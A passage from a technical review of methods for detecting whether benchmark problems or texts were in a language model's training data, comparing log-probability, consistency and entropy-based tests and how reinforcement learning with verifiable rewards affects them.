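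The reasoning is that a model predicts a memorised text partly from a specific memory, which unfamiliar context can disturb, but has no such memory of an unseen text. Xie and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that text in the prompt affects a model somewhat as fine-tuning does, so the prefix would act like a small amount of further training on other material.

Their results on WikiMIA were by far the best of the four tests, with average AUCs of 0.90 to 0.91. Some of this advantage may come from how they made the prefixes. They drew the passages from the benchmark's own non-members, tried one to twelve of them, and reported the best result. WikiMIA's non-members are all pages about recent events, so a prefix made of such pages may also help the model predict other recent pages, which would separate members from non-members by date. In a related experiment, passages resembling the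 text worked better than dissimilar ones. But they report comparable results with random and synthetic prefixes, so date can't be the whole explanation. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) criticises the original procedure for assuming that the tester already has true non-members and that all of them work equally well as prefixes.

In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) used a similar effect to test whole datasets. They placed other examples from a dataset before each example and counted how often this lowered the example's log-probability. Across 13 models, the scores separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, against 0.785 for Min-K%. But when they fine-tuned a model on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, unseen MMLU questions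 also scored high. The method can therefore suggest that a model trained on a benchmark, or on very similar data, but it can't identify which questions leaked.

### How the tests do on pretraining data now

WikiMIA's two groups differ in date as well as membership. MIMIR, a later benchmark, takes both groups from the same datasets, and scores on it were much lower from the start. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) remove more of the other differences. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and discarded any candidate non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in that data. They then selected members that matched the non-members in length and vocabulary, and in date and quality where they could. A classifier that used only the words in each text, and no language model, had an average AUC of 0.50, so little difference in wording remained.

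The table shows average AUCs for the four tests. Xie and colleagues measured the WikiMIA scores on 128-token passages with six models, and the MIMIR scores with a 12-billion-parameter model. The last column averages scores across four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Test | WikiMIA | MIMIR | OLMo-Detect, pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.675 | 0.549 | 0.56 |
| Min-K% | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.57 |
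| Min-K%++ | 0.752 | 0.585 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.565 | 0.53 |

The two newest tests scored highest on WikiMIA but lowest on OLMo-Detect. The other tests that need no labelled examples did little better on the pretraining data, where the highest AUC was 0.61. Min-K%++ may do worse than Min-K% because standardising the probabilities to correct for the text's difficulty also removes some of the membership signal.

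The researchers also ran the tests on members chosen without the matching. On a collection of mathematical web pages, perplexity's AUC rose by 0.29 and Min-K%'s by 0.23. On academic papers, Recall's AUC rose by 0.24. These gains are about as large as the advantages earlier studies reported for new tests, so I would put little weight on any ranking from a benchmark without this matching.

Curated mathematics problems are the exception. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was part of OLMo 2's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected high-quality data. The eight best tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K, against 0.59 on data other than curated mathematics. Repetition doesn't explain the gap, because members from a general web collection appeared about nine times each in the training data and were still harder to detect than problems that appeared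 once or twice. Recall had an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K, which means it ranked the member below the non-member in about 90% of pairs. The problems share a rigid format, and the prefix served as a worked example that made members easier to predict.

OLMo-Detect also includes problems from the models' RLVR stage, and the same eight tests had average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.74 on the two sets from this stage. These scores do not necessarily contradict the claim that log-probability tests weaken after reinforcement learning, because the higher-scoring set also consists of GSM8K problems, and the tests may be detecting the earlier training on GSM8K. Separating the two effects requires an experiment in which the models see the problems only during RLVR.

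### Fixed targets and moving ones

Every pass of pretraining or supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the same text, so a tester who has that text can measure the quantity that training optimised.

RLVR also changes log-probabilities, but those of answers that the model has just written. With GRPO, the model writes a group of answers o₁ … o_G to a problem q. Leaving out the safeguards that limit the size of each step, the update increases

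(1/G) Σ Aᵢ log p(oᵢ | q), where Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards).

Suppose 8 of 32 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each correct answer a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. On the next pass the model writes 32 new answers, which get their own weights. If all 32 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on the model in that update, even though it is a member of the training set.

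A tester therefore has no obvious text to score. The formula has no term for the problem statement or the published solution, and an outside tester has no copy of the answers that training reinforced.

### Scoring the model's own answers

This is why Tao and colleagues ran the older tests on the finished model's own responses. This is the fairest adaptation available, but the tests no longer measure what their designers intended.

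- Perplexity becomes an estimate of the model's average entropy, as the previous section explained.
- Min-K% no longer finds surprising words. Under greedy decoding every token is the model's top choice, so the lowest probabilities mark the steps where the model was least certain.
- Min-K%++ can point the wrong way. If the top token has probability 0.70 and three others have 0.10 each, the top token's standardised score is 0.65. If it has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the score is only 0.18. A more certain model gets a lower score, although the test treats high scores as signs of membership.
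- Recall measures how much a prefix disturbs the model's confidence in its own answer, so it still compares two conditions.

Sampling doesn't fix Min-K%++, because when the model draws a token at a temperature of 1, the standardised score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one by construction, however concentrated the distribution is. Only the shape of the distribution's tail can then affect the result. This may partly explain why Min-K%++ did worse than guessing on several of Tao's datasets, while Recall did best of the four on average.

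### The same members under two kinds of training

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison using Qwen2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. They trained the model on 640 prompts, made up of 64 MATH-500 problems (the members) and 576 other problems, and held out another 64 MATH-500 problems as non-members. The original model solved each of the 128 member and non-member problems in some but not all of 32 attempts, so its answers to the same problem received different rewards.

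One copy of the model trained on the members by supervised fine-tuning, with the written solutions as targets. Another trained by RLVR with GRPO, where a correct final answer earned 1 and a properly formatted one earned a bonus of 0.05. Ten RLVR steps went through all 640 prompts once, so the researchers could compare the two methods after one pass and after two. They ran perplexity (as loss) and Min-K% on the written solutions:

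| Model | AUC, loss | AUC, Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

After RLVR, both tests still performed at chance. The 95% interval for the change in the loss test's AUC after two passes was −0.009 to +0.016, which rules out even a modest improvement in this setup. The training itself had worked, since accuracy on the training prompts rose from 54.9% in the first pass to 71.8% in the second. Of the 64 members, 59 produced at least one group of answers with non-zero weights. Dai and colleagues trained until the entropy of the model's outputs had fallen below half its starting value, so the model also became much more certain.

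RLVR made the model worse at predicting the members' written solutions, raising the loss by 0.24 nats per token after one pass and 0.56 after two. But it raised the loss on the non-members' solutions by almost the same amount, so the gap between the groups, which log-probability tests rely on, stayed below 0.01 nats. By contrast, after supervised fine-tuning, members had a loss 0.16 nats lower than non-members.

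The reward's content seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. Other experiments in the same study used a method that rewards a model for reconstructing the written solution, and its effect did depend on membership. On AIME problems, the model's output layer retained 0.18 nats more information about the members' solutions than about the non-members'. When the reward depends on a fixed text, training again leaves a trace that a tester can find by scoring that text.

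The study covers one model, one dataset and twenty training steps, and longer training might leave some trace in the written solutions. It also doesn't include tests on the model's own answers, so it doesn't evaluate the adaptation by Tao and colleagues.

Training on the members did affect the model's behaviour. Dai and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem before and after RLVR. Accuracy on members rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on non-members fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). This is weak evidence, since each group had only 64 problems, and more of the increase comes from the decline on non-members than from the gain on members. A tester could not identify members from accuracy alone, because a model can solve an easy problem it never trained on.

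## How do consistency tests work, and when do they fail?

Consistency tests measure how similar a model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly, so they don't require finding a text to score. Because long answers rarely match word for word, each test has to define what counts as similar and choose which texts to compare.

### CDD: distance from one greedy answer

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution, in *Generalization or Memorization*. The procedure has five steps:

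1. Generate one greedy answer to the prompt.
2. Sample 50 more answers at a temperature of 0.8.
3. Cut every answer at 100 tokens and compute the edit distance from each sample to the greedy answer, counting one edit for each token inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. Calculate the share of samples whose distance is at most 5% of the length of the longest sample. For 100-token answers, that allows five edits.
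5. Flag the prompt as leaked if the share is above 0.01.

The test compares the samples with the greedy answer rather than the published solution, because the training data may have contained a reworded problem or a different correct solution. The greedy answer is the tester's best guess at the text the model learned.

One of Dong's cases is a programming problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises. The task is to add up those of the first k numbers in a list that have at most two digits. After CodeLlama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model for code, had trained on the problem twice, most of its answers were one-line programs like the published solution. Suppose this one is the greedy answer:

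`return sum(x for x in arr[:k] if len(str(x)) <= 2)`

It has 23 tokens if each word or symbol counts as one. Here is how five of the model's other answers compare with it:

| Sampled answer | Edits from the greedy answer | Close enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | yes |
| Adds square brackets around the expression | 2 | no |
| Names the variable `a` instead of `x` | 3 | no |
| Names the variable `e` and adds square brackets | 5 | no |
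| Adds all k numbers without checking their digits | 14 | no |

The longest sample has 25 tokens, and 5% of 25 is 1.25, so CDD allows only one edit. One answer in five qualifies, a share of 0.2, and CDD flags the problem. Any reader would see the first four answers as the same program, but CDD counts only one of them because the answers are so short. With 100-token answers and the same numbers of edits, the share would have been 0.8. Before training on the problem, the model gave answers with little in common. For example, one program began by sorting the list and another by checking whether the list was short.

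The default threshold is very sensitive. With 50 samples, one close match gives a share of 0.02, which is enough to flag the prompt. Dong and colleagues argue that such matches are improbable without memorisation, because a model that gives its tokens an average probability of 0.95 would repeat a particular 100-token text only about 0.6% of the time. But over 50 samples, the chance of at least one exact match with the greedy answer is 26%, and it rises to 91% if the average probability is 0.97. A model that is confident but has not memorised the text could therefore trigger the default rule often. This affects which prompts CDD flags in practice more than its published AUCs, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

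### SaMIA: overlap with the suspect text

A tester who has the suspect text can compare the samples with that text instead. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called SaMIA, which gives the model the first half of a text and samples ten continuations. SaMIA scores each continuation by the share of words in the true second half that also appear in the continuation, and averages the scores. For the sentence "The museum reopened in April 1998", the prompt would be "The museum reopened". The continuation "in May 1998" would score 2/3, and "after a long closure" would score 0.

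On the Wikipedia benchmark WikiMIA, with the model OPT-6.7B, SaMIA's AUC rose from 0.55 for 32-word texts to 0.80 for 256-word texts. On the longest texts it beat the log-probability tests, whose highest AUC was 0.67. Sampling more continuations raised the average AUC only slightly, from 0.61 with one to 0.65 with five and 0.66 with ten.

These scores are hard to interpret because WikiMIA's members and non-members differ in their wording. Maricato (2026) reports in *Leak It* that a classifier using only the words of each text, with no access to a model, had an AUC of 0.97 on it. On texts from the Pile, a large public training corpus, where members and non-members come from the same sources, the word-only classifier had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the overlap between samples and the true continuation raised the AUC by 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.024. Adding the similarity of the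 samples to each other, which is closer to what CDD measures, raised it by 0.001. So for ordinary pretraining text, neither kind of consistency added detectable information about membership.

The same samples did reveal verbatim memorisation of a minority of texts. Maricato took 500 Pile documents that contained an email address or telephone number and prompted Pythia-6.9B with the text just before it. For 83 of them (16.6%), at least one of 32 samples contained the exact address or number, and the model did not produce it after an unrelated prompt. Averaging over all the samples hides such rare matches, so a tester who wants to prove that a model memorised a particular document should look for the best match instead.

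SaMIA also loses information as each continuation gets longer. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) point out in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* that later words depend on what the model has just written rather than on the original text. One different word near the start can change the rest of the continuation, even if the model would have predicted the remaining original words well. In their experiments, SaMIA had an AUC of 0.503 on Qwen3-8B-Base and between 0.570 and 0.657 on three commercial models. Their alternative restores the original text before each word and samples only the next word, effectively estimating log-probabilities by repeated sampling. It had an AUC of 0.659 on the Qwen model.

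Neither version suits RLVR, which has no fixed target text. CDD needs only the prompt, so a tester can at least apply it there.

### CDD on seven-billion-parameter models

Dong and colleagues deliberately leaked benchmark problems by fine-tuning CodeLlama-7B and CodeGen-6.7B on HumanEval, and Llama2-7B and Bloom-7B on the word problems of GSM8K. They varied the learning rate, the amount of other training data and the number of passes over the leaked problems, from 1 to 20. Some runs used the original problems, and others used variants, such as rephrased problems or different correct solutions. The resulting benchmark has 2,224 cases, each pairing a model with a problem.

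CDD had an AUC of 0.761 on code and 0.846 on the word problems. Perplexity, computed on the published answer, had AUCs of 0.491 and 0.699, and Min-K% had 0.565 and 0.698. CDD's lead was clearest after few passes and when the model had trained on a variant. In the second case, learning a different solution need not make the published one more probable, but the model's samples can still agree with each other.

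Before CodeLlama trained on HumanEval, 0.35% of the comparisons between its answers were exact matches. After just one exposure, that figure was more than 20 times higher.

They also ran CDD on ChatGPT, using stricter settings that required more than 20% of the samples to match the greedy answer exactly. CDD flagged 24% of HumanEval problems for the June 2023 version and 41% for the November version, but none of 90 programming problems published after the model's training data ended. This difference may not mean that HumanEval leaked into the training data, because ChatGPT solved only 6% to 8% of the newer problems, against 61% to 72% of HumanEval. A model that can't solve a problem may well give scattered answers whether or not it trained on it.

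To try to rule out difficulty as the explanation, the researchers rewrote HumanEval, changing the function headers and translating the instructions into German, French and Chinese. CDD then flagged only 10% to 11% of the problems. The model's success rate also fell, to between 43% and 47%, so the rewritten problems were harder for it. The results are consistent with contamination but do not clearly separate its effect from that of difficulty.

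### When a model learns without repeating itself

Sela (2026) tested CDD on much smaller models in *No Memorization, No Detection*, using Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In the main experiment, each model trained on 300 GSM8K problems along with 1, 5 or 10 copies of each of 100 leaked problems. Sela measured how accurately each test told the leaked problems from 100 that the model had never trained on. Similar experiments used HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition problems.

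Three fine-tuning methods changed different amounts of the model. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In the 410-million-parameter model, LoRA trained about 0.8 million parameters at rank 8 and 25 million at rank 256. Full fine-tuning trained all of them. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after three passes over the training set, where guessing gives 0.50:

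| Fine-tuning method | CDD: 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | Perplexity: 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 410-million-parameter model was tested in 27 such conditions across the three datasets. CDD's accuracy was above 0.55 in 7 of them, and perplexity's was above 0.55 in 26. With one copy of each leaked problem, CDD scored between 0.50 and 0.53 in all nine conditions. The setup favoured CDD, because Sela chose the threshold that worked best on the evaluation data instead of the default 0.01.

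Changing CDD's other settings did not help either. For the 410-million-parameter model with rank-8 LoRA and ten copies, accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 across 14 settings of the tolerance, the temperature and the number of samples. Repeating that condition on nine random splits of the data gave an average accuracy of 0.502.

In one GSM8K problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more, so she ends up with 29. The rank-8 model and the fully fine-tuned model had both trained on this problem, but only the fully fine-tuned model had memorised it. Its greedy and sampled answers both repeated the published solution word for word. The rank-8 model had trained on ten copies of the problem, but its greedy answer was 42 and a sampled answer was 38, with different reasoning.

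### The memorisation threshold

CDD's score stays at zero until the samples are nearly identical to the greedy answer. Suppose training raises the average probability of the greedy tokens from 0.50 to 0.80. A log-probability test could easily detect this change, but the chance that a sample repeats a 100-token greedy answer exactly is only about 2 in 10 billion. At 0.99 per token, the chance is 37%. Gradual learning can therefore produce a sudden change in CDD's result.

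In Sela's experiments, CDD performed at chance when the final training loss was between 1.0 and 3.0, and its accuracy rose sharply once the loss fell below about 0.5. For the 410-million-parameter model with rank-8 LoRA, the loss fell from 2.35 to 1.26 in three passes, so the model had clearly learned something, but CDD's accuracy was 0.505. After 20 passes, CDD's accuracy was 0.920.

Sela describes the transition as abrupt, with no zone where CDD partly works, although several conditions gave accuracies between 0.58 and 0.77. Low loss was also not enough for CDD to work. On MATH, after full fine-tuning with ten copies, CDD scored 0.51 while perplexity scored 0.98. Sela does not fully explain why the datasets differ, but suggests that answer length, regular structure or vocabulary might matter.

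Exposure to a problem in training is therefore not enough to make a model keep giving nearly the same answer. The number of repetitions, the size of the model and the method of training also affect whether it does. A negative result from CDD doesn't rule out that the model trained on the problem.

### Why the two studies disagree

Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. With rank-256 LoRA, 20 passes and ten copies, CDD's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.640 for the 70-million-parameter model, 0.765 for the 160-million one and 0.925 for the 410-million one. A seven-billion-parameter model might well cross the threshold after much less exposure. Sela warns against applying the results to larger models, and nobody has repeated the experiment in the same form at that size.

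Sela explains this by the number of trainable parameters. Rank-8 LoRA trains about 4 million parameters in a seven-billion-parameter model but only 98,000 in the smallest Pythia model. However, full fine-tuning of that smallest model trains 70 million parameters, and CDD still had an accuracy of 0.50 after three passes with ten copies. Rank-256 LoRA on the largest model trains only 25 million, and CDD reached 0.92. The size of the original model must therefore matter beyond its effect on the number of trainable parameters.

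The choice of non-members also differs. Sela compared leaked and unseen problems within one fine-tuned model, as a membership test must. Dong and colleagues took their uncontaminated cases from the models before any fine-tuning, so their AUC measures how well CDD distinguishes fine-tuned models from models that have not been fine-tuned. If fine-tuning on code makes all of a model's programs more uniform, the AUC would rise without showing whether the model had seen a particular problem. Sela saw no sign of this effect in small models, where the share of close matches on unseen problems stayed at zero, but it could be larger in bigger models.

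Perplexity's very different results are simpler to explain. Sela computed perplexity on prompts that were part of the training text, within one model at a time. Dong's benchmark includes variants, where the published answer was not the training text, and it pools cases from different models. A perplexity that is low for one model may be ordinary for another, so pooling can hide a signal that is clear within each model. CDD's score is a share of samples, which is easier to compare across models.

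The amount of exposure also matters. Dong's contaminated cases include up to 20 passes over the leaked data, and single exposures are only a small part of that range. The overall AUCs therefore mostly describe repeated exposure, where Sela also found that CDD can work. Dong and Sela disagree mainly about light exposure, where Sela's evidence is more direct but comes from models much smaller than those in common use.

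CDD remains unreliable on larger models trained with reinforcement learning. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) ran it on three openly released models trained this way, with 30 training problems and 30 newer competition problems for each. The AUCs were 0.38, 0.64 and 0.50. At a 5% false positive rate, CDD identified none of the training problems for any model. These samples are small, but Zhang and colleagues similarly found an average AUC of 0.47 for CDD across eight models, some with 32 billion parameters.

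### Min-kNN Distance: several recurring answers

After RLVR, a model's answers to a training problem often fall into a few recurring structures. The greedy answer can follow only one of them, so CDD misses repetition in the others. Zhang and colleagues designed Min-kNN Distance to detect repetition wherever it occurs among the samples.

The tester samples 32 answers, by default at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 1,024 tokens. For each of the 496 pairs, the tester computes the edit distance and divides it by the length of the longer answer, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Each answer's nearest-neighbour distance, NN, is its distance to the most similar other answer. The score is the mean of the k smallest of these:

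Min-kNN(x) = (1/k) Σ NN₍ₜ₎(x),

where NN₍₁₎ is the smallest, the sum runs from t = 1 to k, and k is 10 by default. A low score counts as a sign that the problem was in the training data.

A small example shows the difference from CDD. Suppose a model answers a problem four times, twice by method A and twice by method B. The two A answers are 0.04 apart, the two B answers are also 0.04 apart, and every A answer is 0.60 from every B answer. Each answer then has a nearest neighbour at 0.04. The table compares three measures, with k = 2 for Min-kNN Distance:

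| Case | Share close to the greedy answer (CDD) | Mean of all six distances | Min-kNN Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, greedy answer follows method A | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Two pairs, greedy answer follows a third method | 0 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Four unrelated answers, all 0.45 apart | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the greedy answer uses a method that none of the samples used. This can happen because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most common kind of answer. CDD then gives the same score as for four unrelated answers. The mean distance hardly separates the cases either, because the large distances between the methods outweigh the small ones within each pair.

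Min-kNN Distance also has no cut-off for similarity. If the answers in each pair were 0.20 apart, and the greedy answer were about as far from all of them, CDD would count none of them because its tolerance is 5%. The Min-kNN score would be 0.20, still well below 0.45. This matters for long reasoning, where two answers can follow the same steps in somewhat different words.

Zhang and colleagues found restatements of the problem among the rigid phrases. These restatements come early and appear in all the samples. CDD keeps only the first 100 tokens, so in long answers, much of the text it compares may reveal little about how the model solved the problem.

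With the default settings, five pairs of very similar answers among the 32 are enough to give a low score, even if the other 22 all differ, because both answers in a pair contribute the same small distance. This makes the test more sensitive than CDD, but it can also give a low score to an unseen problem with one standard solution that the model repeats.

### Choosing the settings

Zhang and colleagues varied k and the number of samples on eight models trained with RLVR, and varied the temperature on one of them, SimpleRL-32B. The average AUC improved quickly as k rose from very small values, then levelled off. When k is very small, the score depends on one or two close pairs, which can arise by chance. Models with more RLVR training needed a smaller k for a stable result.

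More samples also raised the AUC steadily up to a plateau, because a recurring answer is more likely to appear twice in a larger sample. But they slowed the test, which took 4.56 seconds per problem with 16 samples and 6.65 seconds with 32 on a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 4.29 seconds for CDD.

Detection was better at higher temperatures and depended more on k at lower ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a low temperature reduces the variety of all answers, which makes it harder to see which problems' answers have collapsed. Sela found the opposite for CDD, whose accuracy on the fully fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model was 0.97 at a temperature of 0.4 and 0.72 at 1.2.

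Both results make sense if the best temperature is one at which the model still repeats its answers to members but not to non-members. Sela's model almost never repeated its answers to unseen problems, so a lower temperature brought more member answers close to the greedy one with little effect on non-members. Models trained with RLVR already give similar answers to many unseen problems, so a higher temperature helps to separate the two groups.

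### What a low distance can reveal

Rewording the problems barely affected Min-kNN Distance. When GPT-4o paraphrased 300 training prompts for a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71. This is useful to a tester who doesn't know the exact wording in the training data, but a low score can't show whether the model trained on this version of a problem or on a close variant.

A low score does not show which training method was used either. OpenR1-Distill-7B was trained by distillation, which means it learned to imitate answers from another model, in this case one that had gone through RLVR. Min-kNN Distance separated the prompts used in distillation from other problems with an AUC of 0.76. Narrow answers can therefore pass from one model to another, so accusing a developer of using a problem in reinforcement learning would require further evidence.

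Pretraining exposure can also make it harder to detect problems used in reinforcement learning. GSM8K often appears in pretraining data, and in one experiment researchers added part of its test set to a model's reinforcement learning. Min-kNN Distance detected the added problems better among the questions with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure than in a random subset of the same size.

The test also separated members from non-members better in mathematics than in code, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.69 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because code allows more varied solutions. Each score is based on 100 members and 100 non-members from different collections, and the unseen mathematics problems came from BeyondAIME, a set designed to be harder than school olympiads. Some of the difference in consistency between members and non-members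 may therefore reflect how hard the problems were for the model.

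## How are random sampling and inserted text used with entropy?

CDD and Min-kNN Distance both sample answers first and differ mainly in what they calculate from the samples. Other membership tests also have two parts. The probe is what the tester does to the model before measuring, such as sampling at random or adding text to the prompt, and the measure is what the tester then calculates. A researcher can therefore build a new test by keeping an old test's probe and changing the measure.

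Tao and colleagues sorted existing tests by the probe they use and what they measure. Perplexity, Min-K% and Min-K%++ use no probe and measure log-probability. Recall adds a non-member prefix and also measures log-probability. CDD samples at random and measures edit distance. Since raw entropy was low for members and non-members alike, Tao and colleagues combined entropy with the two existing probes. Entropy-Temp samples at random, as CDD does, and measures the entropy of the answers. Entropy-Noise adds a non-member prefix, as Recall does, and then measures entropy. They compared both with their main test, Self-Critique, whose probe is a request for a different answer.

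They conclude that entropy is the more sensitive measure for a given probe. The average AUCs on their two main models support this, but the individual results are mixed. Across four sets of problems on each model, Entropy-Temp beat CDD in five of eight comparisons and Entropy-Noise beat Recall in four. Neither Zhang and colleagues, who designed Min-kNN Distance, nor Gwak and colleagues included the two entropy tests in their comparisons, so neither study provides an independent check.

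### Entropy-Temp

The tester gives the model a problem and samples answers at a temperature above zero. At each token, the tester calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution, then combines these values into one score. Tao and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to narrow the model's answers more on problems in the training data than on other problems, so low entropy should suggest that a problem was in that data.

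Sampling can help because a greedy answer follows only one path. Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time. Along A, its average entropy is 0.05 nats per token whether or not it trained on the problem. Along B, the average is 0.05 if it trained on the problem and 0.40 if it did not. The greedy answer follows A, so its average entropy is 0.05 in both cases. Averaged over many samples, the entropy is 0.05 if the model trained on the problem and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085 if it did not.

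Training could plausibly have this effect on method B. Tao and colleagues sampled the training answers at a temperature of 1, so the model would occasionally have tried B on a member problem, and each success would have made the tokens in that answer more probable. The model had no such training on non-member problems.

The tester needs enough samples to see the rarer method. In this example, there is a 35% chance that none of ten samples uses B. A temperature of 2 would raise B's share to 25% and cut that chance to 6%. But high temperatures may also make the model produce odd text, where its entropy rises even on members.

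Entropy should respond to training more gradually than CDD's score, which stays at zero until the samples nearly match the greedy answer. But entropy doesn't compare the answers with each other. If a model writes three quite different solutions and is confident at almost every token, the average entropy is low, even though CDD would find no close matches.

The paper gives no formula for the score, and at least three are possible:

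- **Average entropy** over all tokens and samples, as in the example. A tester could also add up the entropies within each answer and average the totals, which at a temperature of 1 estimates the whole-answer entropy. Longer answers would then tend to get higher scores.
- **Variation between samples**, for instance the standard deviation of their average entropies. In the example this is 0 for the member and 0.105 for the non-member.
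- **Similarity of the entropy sequences** from different samples, which is closest to CDD's idea of consistency.

The tester also has to decide whether to calculate entropy before or after applying the temperature, which the paper doesn't specify either. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats before applying a temperature of 0.5 and 0.35 nats after.

### Entropy-Noise

The "noise" in Entropy-Noise is unrelated text, not random numbers, and it must not have been in the training data. For example, the tester might put a paragraph about a harbour festival before a logic puzzle. The tester then calculates the entropy along the model's answer and combines the values into a score.

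An unfamiliar prefix could raise entropy either more or less for members than for non-members. Recall is based on the assumption that unfamiliar context disturbs a model's memory of a member, which implies a larger rise for members. Policy collapse suggests a smaller rise, because the model has settled on one way of answering a member and will keep to it whatever text comes first. The second argument fits better with the general account by Tao and colleagues, in which non-members keep more variability under a probe. Their paper doesn't give a formula for this test or state which pattern it looks for.

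The choice of score matters because it can reverse the ranking. Here are invented average entropies for two members that react differently and one non-member:

| | Member that the prefix disturbs | Member that stays rigid | Non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy without the prefix | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Entropy with the prefix | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

If the score is the entropy with the prefix, and low values suggest membership, both members rank above the non-member. If the score is the ratio, the rigid member ranks last when high values suggest membership, as in Recall, and the disturbed member ranks last when low values do. The entropy with the prefix looks safest here, but it does well partly because the members already had lower entropy without the prefix. Tao and colleagues found that members often did not.

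The tester must also choose which answer to measure. The model can write a new answer after the prefix, but this may differ from the original in length and method, so the two entropy sequences can't be compared token by token. Alternatively, the tester can feed in the original answer after the prefix and recalculate the entropy at each token. The positions then match, but the model might not have generated that answer after the prefix.

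### Other ways to disturb a model

Studies of other disturbances help with the question of whether members should be fragile or rigid.

Neighbourhood comparison, one of the earlier tests that Tao and colleagues cite, swaps words in the text being tested. For "The museum reopened in April 1998", a tester might write "The gallery reopened in March 1998" and several similar sentences. If the model gives the original a much higher log-probability than these neighbours, the original was probably in the training data, because small changes should make training text much less probable.

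Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Interpolation?*, make the same assumption in a test called PEARL. It corrupts some characters in the input by flipping bits in the text's binary code, at strengths from 0% to 5% of the tokens. The model produces ten outputs at each strength, and PEARL measures how far they are from a reference output, such as the true continuation. If performance drops by more than a threshold between two neighbouring strengths, PEARL classifies the input as memorised. In one example, GPT-4o's completion of a Shakespeare poem got abruptly worse beyond 2% corruption, while its completion of a news article published after the model's release got worse steadily.

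To test PEARL, the researchers fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 texts from its own pretraining data. They set a threshold that flagged 4% of texts from a different collection. After ten passes, PEARL flagged more than 20% of the training texts and about 2% of the others, so it missed most of the texts that the model had been trained on at least eleven times.

PEARL's results also depend on the task. On GPT-4o, it flagged 60 of 100 HumanEval programming problems at the most lenient threshold and 23 at the strictest. When the researchers asked for summaries instead of completions, PEARL still flagged only six of the samples it had flagged earlier, which included Bible passages and newspaper articles. GPT-4o could usually summarise a slightly corrupted text from what remained. Solving a maths problem doesn't require reproducing a fixed text either, so sensitivity to small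 corruptions may also be weak after RLVR.

Gwak and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning. They replaced key information in each question with blanks, then reworded the blanked question in several ways. They measured the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes at each layer, rather than entropy, so their method needs the weights. Removing information shifted the hidden states more for members than for similar questions (fragility), while rewording shifted them less (rigidity). An unrelated prefix leaves the question complete and its wording unchanged, so these results do not predict how members should react to Entropy-Noise.

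The strength of the disturbance also matters, as work on images shows. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random numbers, called noise, and repeatedly predicting and removing the noise. Li, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, added a little noise to an image and had the model predict it at five nearby steps. They expected the predictions to have lower entropy for members, and their entropy maps of example images fit this. But their score is the average distance between the five predictions, so it is closer to a consistency test.

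On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a random half of the images served as members. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the test had an AUC of 0.957 using five queries per image, compared with 0.881 using twelve for the best earlier method in the comparison. With a standard deviation of 1, the usual amount in these models, the AUC fell to 0.806, which the researchers attribute to strong noise destroying the structure of the image. Even with the weaker noise, the test identified only 1.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

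A prefix may be too weak to affect the model, or so strong that it hides any difference between members and non-members. Tao and colleagues varied the wording of Self-Critique's instruction but report no similar experiment with the prefix's length or topic.

### How the prefix probe failed on logic puzzles

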